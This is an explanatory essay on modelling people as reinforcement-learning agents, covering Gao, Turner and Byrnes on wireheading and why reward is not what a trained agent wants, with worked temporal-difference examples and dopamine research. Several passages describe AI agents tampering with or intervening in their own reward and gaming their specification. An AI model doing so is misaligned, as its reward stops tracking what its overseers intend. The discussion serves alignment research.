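# Humans as reinforcement-learning agents: reward, wireheading, addiction and caring

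## What does it mean to treat a person as a reinforcement-learning agent?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a numerical signal called the reward changes what a system tends to do. Computer scientists use RL to train programs that play games and control robots. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how food, warmth, pain and company shape animal behaviour. Treating a person as an RL agent means supposing that one set of brain circuits, the reward system, computes something like this reward signal, and that the rest of the brain gradually takes on whatever habits, plans and wishes the signal strengthens.

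*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, rests on the "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the total reward an agent expects to receive. If people are reinforcement-learning agents, their reward is a signal in the brain, and an electrode in the right place could, in principle, supply more of it than any meal, friendship or career. Yet most people who hear of such a device do not want one. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), argued in 2022 that this is because reward trains the brain but leaves people mostly wanting things other than reward.

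### The parts of a learning agent

Every morning, a commuter who has just moved to a new town reaches a corner with a bakery round it. On her first day, she has no view about whether to turn or walk on. Her policy is whatever turns that situation into an action. *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook chapter by Barto, defines a policy as a function that gives every available action a probability in every state. At this corner, her policy might give a 5 per cent chance of turning and a 95 per cent chance of walking on. In Gao's analogy, a person's policy includes the whole brain outside the reward system, with its memories, language and plans.

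One morning she turns, buys a warm roll and eats it. The reward function is the rule that determines which events produce reward and how much. Hers might give 1 for sugar and fat on an empty stomach and 0 for walking past. The reward signal is the 1 itself, which reaches the RL algorithm. The algorithm then adjusts her policy so that she turns at the corner more often. The turn, the shop sign, the smell and her blue raincoat all came before the roll, and the algorithm has to determine which of them to strengthen, a problem called credit assignment. Simple algorithms do this crudely, for instance by strengthening whatever came shortly before the reward.

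Standing at the corner gives her no reward, but after a few good mornings she expects reward to follow. The value function is a learned estimate of the reward that will follow from a situation or a plan. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the reward signal as representing short-term desirability and the value function as representing long-term desirability.

### The prediction-error rule

One common way to learn values is to compare each estimate with what happens next. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the method with a driver on the way home, who can revise the expected journey time at every stage and need not reach the front door to find out that the first guess was wrong. The rule has two lines:

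δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimate for the present situation, and V(next) is the estimate for the one that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps later counts 0.81 times as much. The difference δ, called the reward prediction error, is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The learning rate α sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

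Suppose the roll gives a reward of 1, no further reward follows it, α is 0.2 and V(bakery) starts at 0. On the first visit δ is 1, so V rises to 0.2. On the second visit δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and V rises to 0.36. On the third, δ is 0.64 and V rises to 0.488. After n visits V equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which approaches 1 while δ shrinks towards 0. The commuter learns nothing more from a reward she fully expects, however much she enjoys it. If the bakery ran out of rolls on the fourth morning, δ would be −0.488 and V would fall to about 0.39.

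The corner gains value as well, one visit behind the bakery, because V(next) enters the rule for the corner. Setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Visit | δ at the corner | V(corner) afterwards | δ in the bakery | V(bakery) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.104 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.384 | 0.181 | 0.512 | 0.590 |

These local corrections add up to the right overall correction. At the start of the fourth visit, the corner's estimate was 0.104 and the walk then yielded 1, so the estimate was 0.896 too low. The two errors on that visit, 0.384 and 0.512, add up to exactly 0.896. *Temporal-Difference Learning* derives the general identity, which is exact only if the estimates stay fixed during the episode and approximate if the learning steps are small. An agent can therefore learn about distant rewards even though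 each update uses only the next step. Neuroscientists have compared δ with the activity of the brain's dopamine neurons, though this comparison has come under scrutiny in recent years, according to The Transmitter's *Reward system* page.

### Why an agent learns only from what it tries

An agent can use its experience in two ways. Model-free learning stores tendencies or values that the agent acts on directly, while model-based learning builds a model of the world that the agent uses to plan. A purely model-free commuter who hears on the radio that the bakery has closed for the week would still turn at the corner, because V(corner) is high and nothing has yet happened there to lower it. A model-based commuter would foresee the locked door and walk on. People seem to use both kinds of learning. *When will's wont wants wanting* (Dayan, 2021) uses this distinction, along with others from the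 neuroscience of RL, to analyse conflicts between short-term temptations and long-term goals.

An agent that can plan still needs experience, because a model of the world does not give it access to its reward function. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, includes this limit in his definition of a model-based agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). Such an agent cannot query its reward function about hypothetical situations and can only observe what the function does in practice. His example is someone who expects to dislike a film on a second viewing and finds that it is even better. The commuter can imagine a new pastry in detail, but this gives her only her own prediction of the reward. She has to try the pastry to get a value of r for the equation.

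The same holds for an electrode. Suppose that one press of its button would give a reward of 10, on a scale where a roll gives 1. As long as she never presses it, its learned value stays at 0. One press gives δ = 10 and raises the value to 2, twice the most that the bakery's value could ever reach. The proofs that this kind of learning reaches the best possible policy assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which no person does.

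These numbers leave out generalisation. A person can form an attitude to something she has never tried, based on similar things she has tried and on what other people report. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes his avoidance of heroin this way. In his account, the "critic", the part of the system that evaluates how well things are going, shaped his habits through everything else in his life. Those habits happen to generalise to refusing heroin, even though the critic would rate the drug highly if he ever took it.

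### Wireheading

Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the reward system instead of on the things that normally trigger it. The name goes back to experiments on rats. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the idea to work by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. The rat could press the bar again without understanding the wiring or having any concept of reward.

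Writers on AI also apply the word "wireheading" to machines. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* compares it to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that tracks how satisfied the agent is, while the agent's goals in the world remain unmet. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an agent that intervenes in the delivery of its own reward, so that the reward no longer indicates what it was supposed to.

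In the short post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao (2022) uses "wireheading" more narrowly than most. He reserves it for direct tampering with the signal that enters the RL algorithm, and gives drugs that mimic dopamine as a human example. He distinguishes this from three other behaviours. An agent can game its specification by changing the real world in a way that scores well but that its designers did not intend. It can feed its reward function false inputs without changing the function, as a virtual-reality headset does. It can also alter the reward function itself, which Gao illustrates with meditation. The wider definition given above covers tampering with the signal or the function, since both act on the reward system, but it leaves out false inputs like the headset's.

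The reward signal is a quantity that drives learning. It is also different from felt pleasure, and Byrnes suspects that its relation to conscious enjoyment is complicated.

### Gao's four claims

Gao describes people as RL agents in a few paragraphs of *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, dated 21 September 2022 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong. He uses "RL agent" to mean a policy together with an algorithm that keeps updating it as new experience comes in. This definition fits humans, whose brains never stop learning from experience. His account consists of four claims.

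- The reward system trains the rest of the brain. The "reward circuitry" plays the part of the RL algorithm, and everything else in the brain is the policy that it optimises.
- People refuse wireheading because they identify with the trained part. The wishes a person calls her own are the learned desires of the policy. The policy can know that an electrode would maximise reward, but the reward circuitry, which Gao considers rather dumb by comparison, does not register the option until the current flows. It would then rewire the rest of the brain to want the electrode left in.
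- Addiction follows when the trained part fails to foresee a consequence. The policy normally outwits the reward circuitry by keeping certain rewards out of reach. When it misjudges what an action will lead to, the reward arrives and changes what the person wants.
- Human caring needs no special algorithm. The factors that determine whether an artificial agent wireheads also determine whether a person does: how powerful the RL algorithm is, how easy wireheading is to carry out, and which kinds of policy the learning process favours.

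The whole analogy depends on the training relation, but the account of addiction could be wrong even if the other claims are right. That account is also the easiest to check against real people, because it implies that someone who sees the consequences clearly has a good chance of escaping them. The account of refusal depends partly on what "you" refers to, which brain measurements alone will not settle.

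Gao was replying to Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, who had argued earlier in 2022 that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that lead to it, but that this does not by itself make reward what a trained agent wants. Gao accepted this but disputed the inference that wireheading is therefore unlikely, since a powerful enough algorithm might still find and favour policies that tamper with the reward. The two held similar views about people. Turner had already suggested that people usually avoid wireheading because, given the values they have learned, they do not want to become the person it would make them.

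Byrnes (2020) had drawn a similar picture before either of them in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*. He described the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that he credits with learning and planning, as a planner that older brain structures steer with reward. Someone who tries a new food and finds it delicious immediately has a new goal, which she may pursue with all her intelligence, even changing where she shops. The same person may refuse a drug for fear of addiction. Byrnes noted that she can do this because merely thinking about the drug does not give her the goal of taking it.

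His 2021 essay describes this as two characters, an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon sees the reward signal and the strength of the agent's desire, and nudges the desire towards the reward whenever the two differ. If the agent has 10 points of desire for a situation that brings −5 points of reward, the demon's first edit would lower the desire to 7, using the rule above with a learning rate of 0.2. Byrnes calls the demon a simpleton because it understands neither the world nor the meaning of the desires it changes.

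Byrnes and Gao differ on where planning comes from. Byrnes assumes that planning is built into the brain's design. In Gao's version, the planner may be a product of learning, since he speaks of a "mesa-optimizer", a system produced by training that itself searches for ways to reach some objective.

The demon also shows an ambiguity in Gao's term "reward circuitry". Byrnes's demon receives the reward signal but doesn't know what determines it, and the reward function is separate from it, whereas Gao's term covers both. In the bakery, the rule that sugar on an empty stomach yields 1 belongs to the reward function, and the update V ← V + αδ belongs to the learning procedure. Either can change without the other. For example, a full stomach lowers the reward for the roll without changing the update rule. An electrode might also act on either one. If it raised r to 10, learning would stop once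 V reached 10. If it instead held δ at a positive value regardless of V, V would keep rising with every press.

When Gao calls the circuitry dumb, he could mean that the reward function recognises only a few simple kinds of event, or that the learning procedure makes crude corrections, and only after the fact. His explanation of why people can refuse the electrode depends on the second meaning. People could still refuse it however sophisticated the reward function was, provided that the brain learned only from rewards it had already received.

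## How closely does the brain's reward system match a learning algorithm?

Gao's first claim is that the reward circuitry trains the rest of the brain. For this to be literally true, the brain must have a signal that carries the prediction error δ, connections that change when δ arrives, a source for the reward r, and a planner whose goals those changes shape. Neuroscientists have a candidate for each, though the evidence is far better for some than for others.

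### Where the parts are

The candidate for δ is the activity of dopamine neurons. These neurons are few, and the relevant ones sit in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra, but their fibres spread widely. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes their output as a global reward signal to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. According to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, the VTA projects mainly to the lower striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The substantia nigra projects mainly to the upper striatum, which researchers more often associate with movement.

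The striatum is the best candidate for where the brain stores values and action tendencies, because information about the current situation and the error meets there, as the update V ← V + αδ requires. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) points out that dopamine fibres, which carry the error, end on the same tiny spines that receive signals about the situation from the cortex. The paper also cites evidence that pulses of dopamine change the strength of connections in the striatum.

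The source of the reward r is less certain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a map of the brain that Byrnes assembled from the neuroscience literature. On this map, a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules set by the genome and produces reward. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and plans with it. The steering subsystem has its own simple form of vision in the superior colliculus, which detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

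The essay describes this theory as "far from validated in its details". Part of its evidence is a 2023 study of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If the genome had to specify many separate reward rules, these regions would need many specialised cells. But they also need specialised cells to control breathing, heart rate and reflexes, so the finding is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that these cells compute reward.

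Songbirds offer a more direct look at a reward function. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. These error signals go quiet when the bird sings to a mate. The reward function can't be entirely hardwired, because the bird had to learn the song it measures its notes against. Gao's analogy depends on distinguishing the reward circuitry from the parts of the brain that are trained, but that distinction is blurred even in birds.

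### From juice to light

The case for dopamine as δ began with recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice.

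The most informative trials were those in which a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice. The neurons' firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though no cue marked that moment.

The prediction-error rule produces the same pattern. As with the commuter and her roll, the error at the reward shrinks with practice. After long training, the only error left comes at the earliest event the learner could not predict. The monkey could not predict when the light would appear, so the light suddenly raised V from about 0 to about 1, and the error δ was positive. The juice then arrived as expected, so δ was 1 − 1 = 0. When no juice came, δ was 0 − 1 = −1.

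The response depends on the timing of the reward as well as its amount. When experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the burst at the juice returned. If the juice was late, there was also a pause at the usual time, but there was no pause if it was early, as though the early juice had cancelled the expectation. To get precise timing from the learning rule, Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate weight for every moment after the light. They acknowledged that this choice had little support, because virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over longer periods.

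Some of the recorded activity does not look like a reward prediction error. Each kind of response appeared in only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. New stimuli that made the monkey turn and look also set off bursts the first few times they appeared, whether or not they brought a reward. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts that food and juice did, so it seemed that the neurons carried information about good events and some other system handled bad ones.

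### Creating an error with a laser

Recordings show that dopamine activity resembles δ, but they don't show that it causes learning. Experimenters can test this using a phenomenon called blocking. Suppose a rat already knows that a sound means sugar, and an experimenter then adds a light to the sound. The sound fully predicts the sugar, so δ is 0 and the rat learns almost nothing about the light. If dopamine carries δ, an artificial burst of dopamine when the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the light.

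In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this link in rats. The rats spent 14 or 15 sessions learning that a 30-second sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. In the main group, the dopamine neurons of the VTA carried a light-sensitive protein, and a laser activated these neurons for one second whenever the sugar water arrived. One control group received the laser but lacked the protein, while another had the protein but received the stimulation between trials.

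A day later the flashing light came on by itself, with no sugar. On its first presentation, the main group spent significantly more time in the port than either control group. Averaged over three presentations, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), so this well-known result depends largely on a single trial per rat. Some fading is expected, since each presentation without sugar teaches the rat that the light doesn't predict sugar. However, when the same team demonstrated ordinary blocking without lasers, the effect was significant over three presentations (p = 0.003) but not on the first (p = 0.095).

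The team's experiments on unlearning look more robust. After training, they replaced the sugar with plain water or nothing, which should produce a negative prediction error and make the rats lose interest. Rats that received dopamine stimulation when the sugar was due kept going to the port more than controls did, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. They still went less than they had before, perhaps because the stimulation did not fully cancel the natural pause in dopamine firing.

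These results could also mean that the laser made the sugar better, raising the reward r rather than the prediction error δ. To test this, Steinberg and colleagues paired the stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water that the rats liked equally. The rats continued to like both equally. Driving dopamine neurons with an electrode may therefore be more like holding δ up, so that the learned value never levels off, than like delivering a large r.

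Studies of other animals support the same conclusion. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw one picture followed by juice and another followed by juice plus dopamine stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer the picture that led to stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* studied mice, whose dopamine activity reflects the value they predict when a picture appears and the error in that prediction when the water reward comes. Changing dopamine activity at the time of the reward affected learning, but changing it when the picture appeared did not.

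### Dopamine drugs in people

Researchers can't use lasers to control neurons in healthy volunteers, so most of the causal evidence in people comes from drugs. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave one group L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and another group haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won £1 with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2. In another pair, one symbol lost £1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2.

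The L-DOPA group won more money than the haloperidol group, £66.7 on average against £61.0, but did not lose significantly less (£26.7 against £28.9). Brain scans showed larger responses to prediction errors in the striatum under L-DOPA. From the size of these responses, the team estimated that a £1 prize had the effect of £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol, relative to placebo. A simple learning model that used these two values in place of £1 reproduced the volunteers' choices.

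This elegant result has not held up well. In *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate the part of the experiment that dealt with gains.

| | Pessiglione and colleagues | Chakroun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 on each drug | 31 men, each tested on both drugs |
| L-DOPA | 100 mg | 150 mg |
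| Haloperidol | 1 mg | 2 mg |
| Choices | Gains, losses and neutral pairs | Gains only |
| Average won on L-DOPA | £66.7 | 39.7 rewards |
| Average won on haloperidol | £61.0 | 39.6 rewards |

The volunteers did slightly better on placebo than on either drug, but the difference was not reliable. Chakroun and colleagues suggest that leaving out the losses, and perhaps using higher doses, contributed to the different outcome. Haloperidol is also an imprecise tool, because at low doses it can increase dopamine release by blocking the receptors through which dopamine neurons limit their own activity.

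Both drugs did lower the amount of evidence people needed before making a choice, but that is an effect on acting, not on learning. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* also failed to find the stronger error signals that Pessiglione and colleagues had reported, and notes that the original difference appeared only between the two drugs, not against placebo. The claim that dopamine trains people therefore relies heavily on studies of rats, mice and monkeys. The human results don't contradict it, but they would not establish it on their own.

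### Is one number enough?

The update rule gives each situation a single value, the average reward to expect, so a guaranteed half roll and a coin toss between a whole roll and nothing both end up at 0.5. A proposal known as distributional coding holds that the brain keeps more information because different dopamine neurons weight good and bad surprises differently. Suppose one neuron learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. For the coin toss, its estimate V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance, at 3(1 − V) = V, so V is 0.75. A neuron with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. For the guaranteed half roll, both settle at 0.5, so the gap between their estimates indicates how risky an option is.

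Different units could also predict reward over different stretches of time by using different discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 one step later both have a value of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, their values are 0.9 and 0.5, so the combined output of the two units distinguishes them.

People's behaviour fits one part of this idea. In the data from Chakroun and colleagues, a model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors described choices better than a model with one rate, under placebo and under both drugs. This does not show that individual neurons differ in their biases. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, an article that applies the theory to autism therapy, draws on recent work to argue that a single number probably cannot capture the range of dopamine responses across tasks and brain regions.

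A single number also has a practical drawback, which Schultz and colleagues raised in 1997. A learner that knows only that things went better than expected, and not in what way, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Fruit flies seem to avoid this problem. According to Asterisk, a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sensitive to a different combination of internal states and outside cues, and they send signals to separate compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning.

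In mammals, the prediction error also varies across the striatum. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* finds that dopamine in the upper outer part reflects only a partial prediction error. This partial error is the difference between the outcome and what the visible stimulus predicted, and it leaves out the animal's other reasons for expecting a reward.

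*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) found a larger departure at the tail of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and on the other side if they were mostly high. Dopamine in the lower striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. At the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to the reward.

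The tail signal also depended on more than movement. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice in response to the same sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret it as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. The commuter had a 5 per cent chance of turning at the corner on her first day. If she had turned, the error would have been 0.95, whether the bakery was open or shut.

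Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum during a choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound, while the same stimulation in the lower striatum did not. A learner with only the tail's dopamine signal would repeat whatever it did first, and in the team's simulations it could not learn to pursue reward. When combined with a reward prediction error, the signal helps the learner keep making a good choice. Some of what people do every day may therefore come from a process that strengthens actions because they have done them before, with reward involved only at the start.

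### Other explanations of the same signal

Some researchers accept that dopamine drives learning but doubt that it adds value to things. After the blocking experiment, a rat might go to the port because the light has acquired a high V or because it now makes the rat expect sugar. The test can't distinguish these explanations. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that tried to separate them by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships between events, with and without reward. The cues became associated with the specific events that followed them but did not acquire value.

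If that is right, dopamine helps build the model of the world as well as the simple store of values the update rule describes. For Gao's analogy, this would mean the reward system changes what a person believes will happen, and her wishes follow from those beliefs.

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) rejects the prediction-error account more completely. It proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find what regularly came before it. Suppose that a bell rings 100 times and food follows 10 of those rings, but food never comes without the bell. The bell predicts food only 10 per cent of the time, but it came before the food every time, which makes it a good candidate for a cause. An animal that also knows how often bells and food occur can use how often the bell preceded food to work out how likely food is to follow the bell. The paper reports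 that, across eight tests of the two theories, the results from every animal contradicted the prediction-error account and fitted the backward-looking one.

The disagreement matters less for viewing people as RL agents than it might seem, because in both theories a meaningful event causes dopamine release, which changes how the animal later responds to the events that preceded it. The theories differ on how credit is assigned to those earlier events.

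Dopamine could also control the learning rate α instead of carrying δ. It would then determine how much an animal learns from an event, while another signal indicated whether the event was good or bad. The blocking experiment is evidence against the idea that dopamine controls only α. When δ is 0, αδ is 0 however large α is, so the rats should have learned nothing about the light from the stimulation. However, the rats may not have predicted the sugar perfectly, and a much larger α could have magnified the small remaining error. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the blocking result was modest.

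No experiment has yet settled the debate over the reward-prediction-error hypothesis of dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, May 2026), a review, still ranks it among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Rival theories have mostly added to the list of things dopamine does, and the original hypothesis still fits best in the lower striatum.

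### What the brain learns without reward

People know many things that have never brought them any reward. The commuter knows where the post office is before she has ever needed a stamp. The prediction-error rule cannot explain how she learned this, because δ is 0 at every step when r is 0 and nothing nearby has any value.

Experimenters study this kind of learning with a procedure called sensory preconditioning. A rat first hears a tone and then sees a light, with no reward. Later it learns that the light means food. When the experimenter plays the tone again, the rat acts as if food is coming, although the tone has never been followed by food. The rat must have learned the link between the tone and the light before either predicted a reward.

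*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* treats the rule for rewards as one example of a wider principle, that a major function of the brain is to learn accurate predictions and correct them when they fail. The principle suits the cortex well because the next moment of sight and sound corrects every detail of what the learner expected, whereas reward provides only one number, or a handful, after an event. In Byrnes's map, as Asterisk presents it, the cortex starts out much like an untrained neural network and discovers patterns in the world through experience. This is still a hypothesis, and it is less well tested than anything in the dopamine literature.

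Reward still affects what the cortex learns. It determines where a person goes and what she looks at, so a commuter who turns down a street every morning to buy a roll gets to know that street and not the next one. Dopamine also reaches the frontal cortex directly, where it strongly influences working memory.

Dopamine also seems to take part in learning about the world when there is no reward to gain, so the division between reward learning and predictive learning is not clean. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats during sensory preconditioning. Release in two parts of the striatum followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

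Gao's first claim is therefore too broad. Animal studies provide good evidence that dopamine trains the striatum, and that this changes which situations an animal approaches and which actions it takes, but there is much less evidence that reward trains everything else. A person's knowledge probably comes mostly from prediction, and reward shapes how she uses it. This narrower claim fits Gao's explanation of why people refuse an electrode, because someone can learn all about the device without any reward having shaped that knowledge.

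In the final test of the same experiment, dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens reflected the value they had inferred for the cue, with support from a region of the frontal cortex. The dopamine system can therefore draw on the planner's inferences before any reward arrives. This is also evidence against Gao's description of the reward circuitry as too simple to register an option until it has produced a reward.

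## If reward trains the brain, why do people want things other than reward?

Dopamine changes which things an animal approaches, but we can't tell from this alone what a rewarded person will come to want. Someone whose brain registers a reward during dinner with friends might afterwards want the dinner, the friends or the reward itself. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the person will mostly want the dinner and the friends.

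Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. At dinner, such an agent would choose the reward with no pizza over the pizza with no reward. An agent can meet this definition without an explicit idea of reward.

### What a pizza dinner strengthens

Turner's main example is a trip to a pizza shop after work. On the way, the diner thinks it will be fun to see her friends and the shop is nearby. At the till, she takes out her wallet. When the slice is in front of her, she lifts it to her mouth and takes a bite because she is hungry and the slice is hers.

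The taste triggers reward in her brain, and credit assignment then identifies the thoughts and movements that led to it. These become more likely in similar situations, so next week she is a little more likely to call her friends, walk to the shop and reach for her wallet. None of the strengthened thoughts was about reward, and strengthening them didn't add one that was.

Turner also considers what would have happened if the diner had spent the walk thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, making her more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Enough dinners like this would push her towards wireheading. But she would still have had to think about the shop door and the till to get her pizza, so some of the credit would go to those thoughts.

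Turner first described reward as strengthening only the thoughts that led to it. He revised this in November 2022 because learning can also create new thoughts, such as a person's thought that she shouldn't buy pizza when she is mostly full. A thought about reward could therefore form too, but Turner sees no special reason to expect it.

The argument assumes that credit for a reward goes to whatever the person had in mind. The animal experiments support this only indirectly. They show that dopamine strengthens a response to a light or a tone, but nobody has traced the credit for a meal to a person's thoughts about her friends.

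### A planner and an editor

Byrnes had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, starting from agents that plan. His planner begins with no desires. When a reward is larger or smaller than expected, the process that edits the planner's desires needs a rule of thumb for choosing which ones to change. Byrnes suggests that it changes the desirability of whatever the planner is thinking about at that moment.

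If an unexpected reward of 1 arrives while she is thinking about pizza and friends, the desirability of each rises by 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.2. She can then use everything she knows to get more of both, for instance by booking a table or making up with a friend.

On this account, the planner and editor together maximise reward, though only roughly, because the editor's rules are crude. The planner itself pursues other things, such as pizza and friends. This explains how a textbook can describe an RL agent as maximising reward even though the part of the agent that makes plans has other aims.

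Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to choose one option over another, including wanting to get out of debt and craving another cigarette. Training by reward need not produce consistent desires. Someone can want both to start the day early and to stay in bed, and which she does may depend on how she thinks about the morning. A person trained this way is unlikely to maximise any single quantity, including reward.

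Byrnes thinks people also learn to make dozens of separate predictions about a plan, such as whether it will lead to eating a lot, tensing up or laughing. In his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions into an overall score, with weights that depend on the state of the body. Plans that involve food score higher when a person is hungry and lower when she is too full. If she is short of salt, the idea of a salty cracker can become attractive as soon as it occurs to her, with no trial and error.

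The reward signal therefore depends partly on what she has already learned. The brainstem gets her salt level from her body, but the information that the cracker contains salt comes from a learned prediction. This fits the finding that dopamine in rats reflected a value they had only inferred. The editor thus judges the planner's ideas less independently than the simple version suggests.

### Why candy keeps the credit

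A learning process that credits whatever a person is thinking about when reward arrives will sometimes credit the idea of reward itself. Byrnes gives several reasons why this idea may still get only a small share of the credit.

One possible reason is timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever came slightly before the prediction error, the reward signal is a poor candidate for credit because it arrives with the error. This argument is weaker for the thought of the signal, which can come earlier, since a person can look forward to a pleasure just as she can look forward to a piece of candy.

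Another reason, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", is that the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit for it. A child learns that eating candy brings a certain reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain go with the same reward, but by then candy predicts it so well that there is almost no prediction error left. The brain signals therefore get almost no credit, like the light in the blocking experiments.

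The learning rule from the bakery can show how strong this effect is if each idea in mind has its own value, the values add up to a total prediction, and the error in that prediction updates every value. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the value of candy after 20 rewards is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.988, which leaves an error of about 0.012. If she now starts thinking about the neural signal whenever she eats candy, the first piece raises the signal's value by only about 0.002. Later pieces can never raise it above about 0.006, because candy and the signal split the remaining error equally.

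| Rewards before she learns of the signal | Value of candy at that point | Eventual value of candy | Eventual value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.744 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

Whether an agent comes to want reward depends on whether it learns about reward before it values other things. In a 2025 reassessment of his essay, Turner noted that people come to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He had made a similar argument about AI systems, but he withdrew it for language models because they are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

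However, children don't need neuroscience to know that some things feel good. A child may have the idea of a nice feeling almost as early as the idea of candy, which would put her in the first row of the table. The order of learning therefore explains why few people long for activity in their dopamine neurons much better than it explains why they would not long for pleasure.

Byrnes also suggests that the brain may be biased towards crediting simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas. The amygdala seems to work with the simple patterns, while parts of the prefrontal cortex can draw on more abstract knowledge. He says he is still confused about how this works. Such a bias would favour the taste of candy over a theory about neurons, but it might favour a pleasant feeling just as much as a taste.

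### Wanting to feel good

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wish for reward, which is wanting more of it other things being equal, from a strong wish, which is caring about nothing else. His account predicts the weak wish, because when something good happens, the idea of reward gets only some of the credit, and the rest goes to food, friendship and everything else people are thinking about. He believes that almost everyone has the weak wish and almost no one has the strong one, insofar as wanting reward is the same as wanting to feel good.

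Turner concedes more than his title suggests. In a footnote, he imagines offering someone who is about to eat pizza a choice between the pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories. If their goal were simply to eat pizza, they would choose the pizza.

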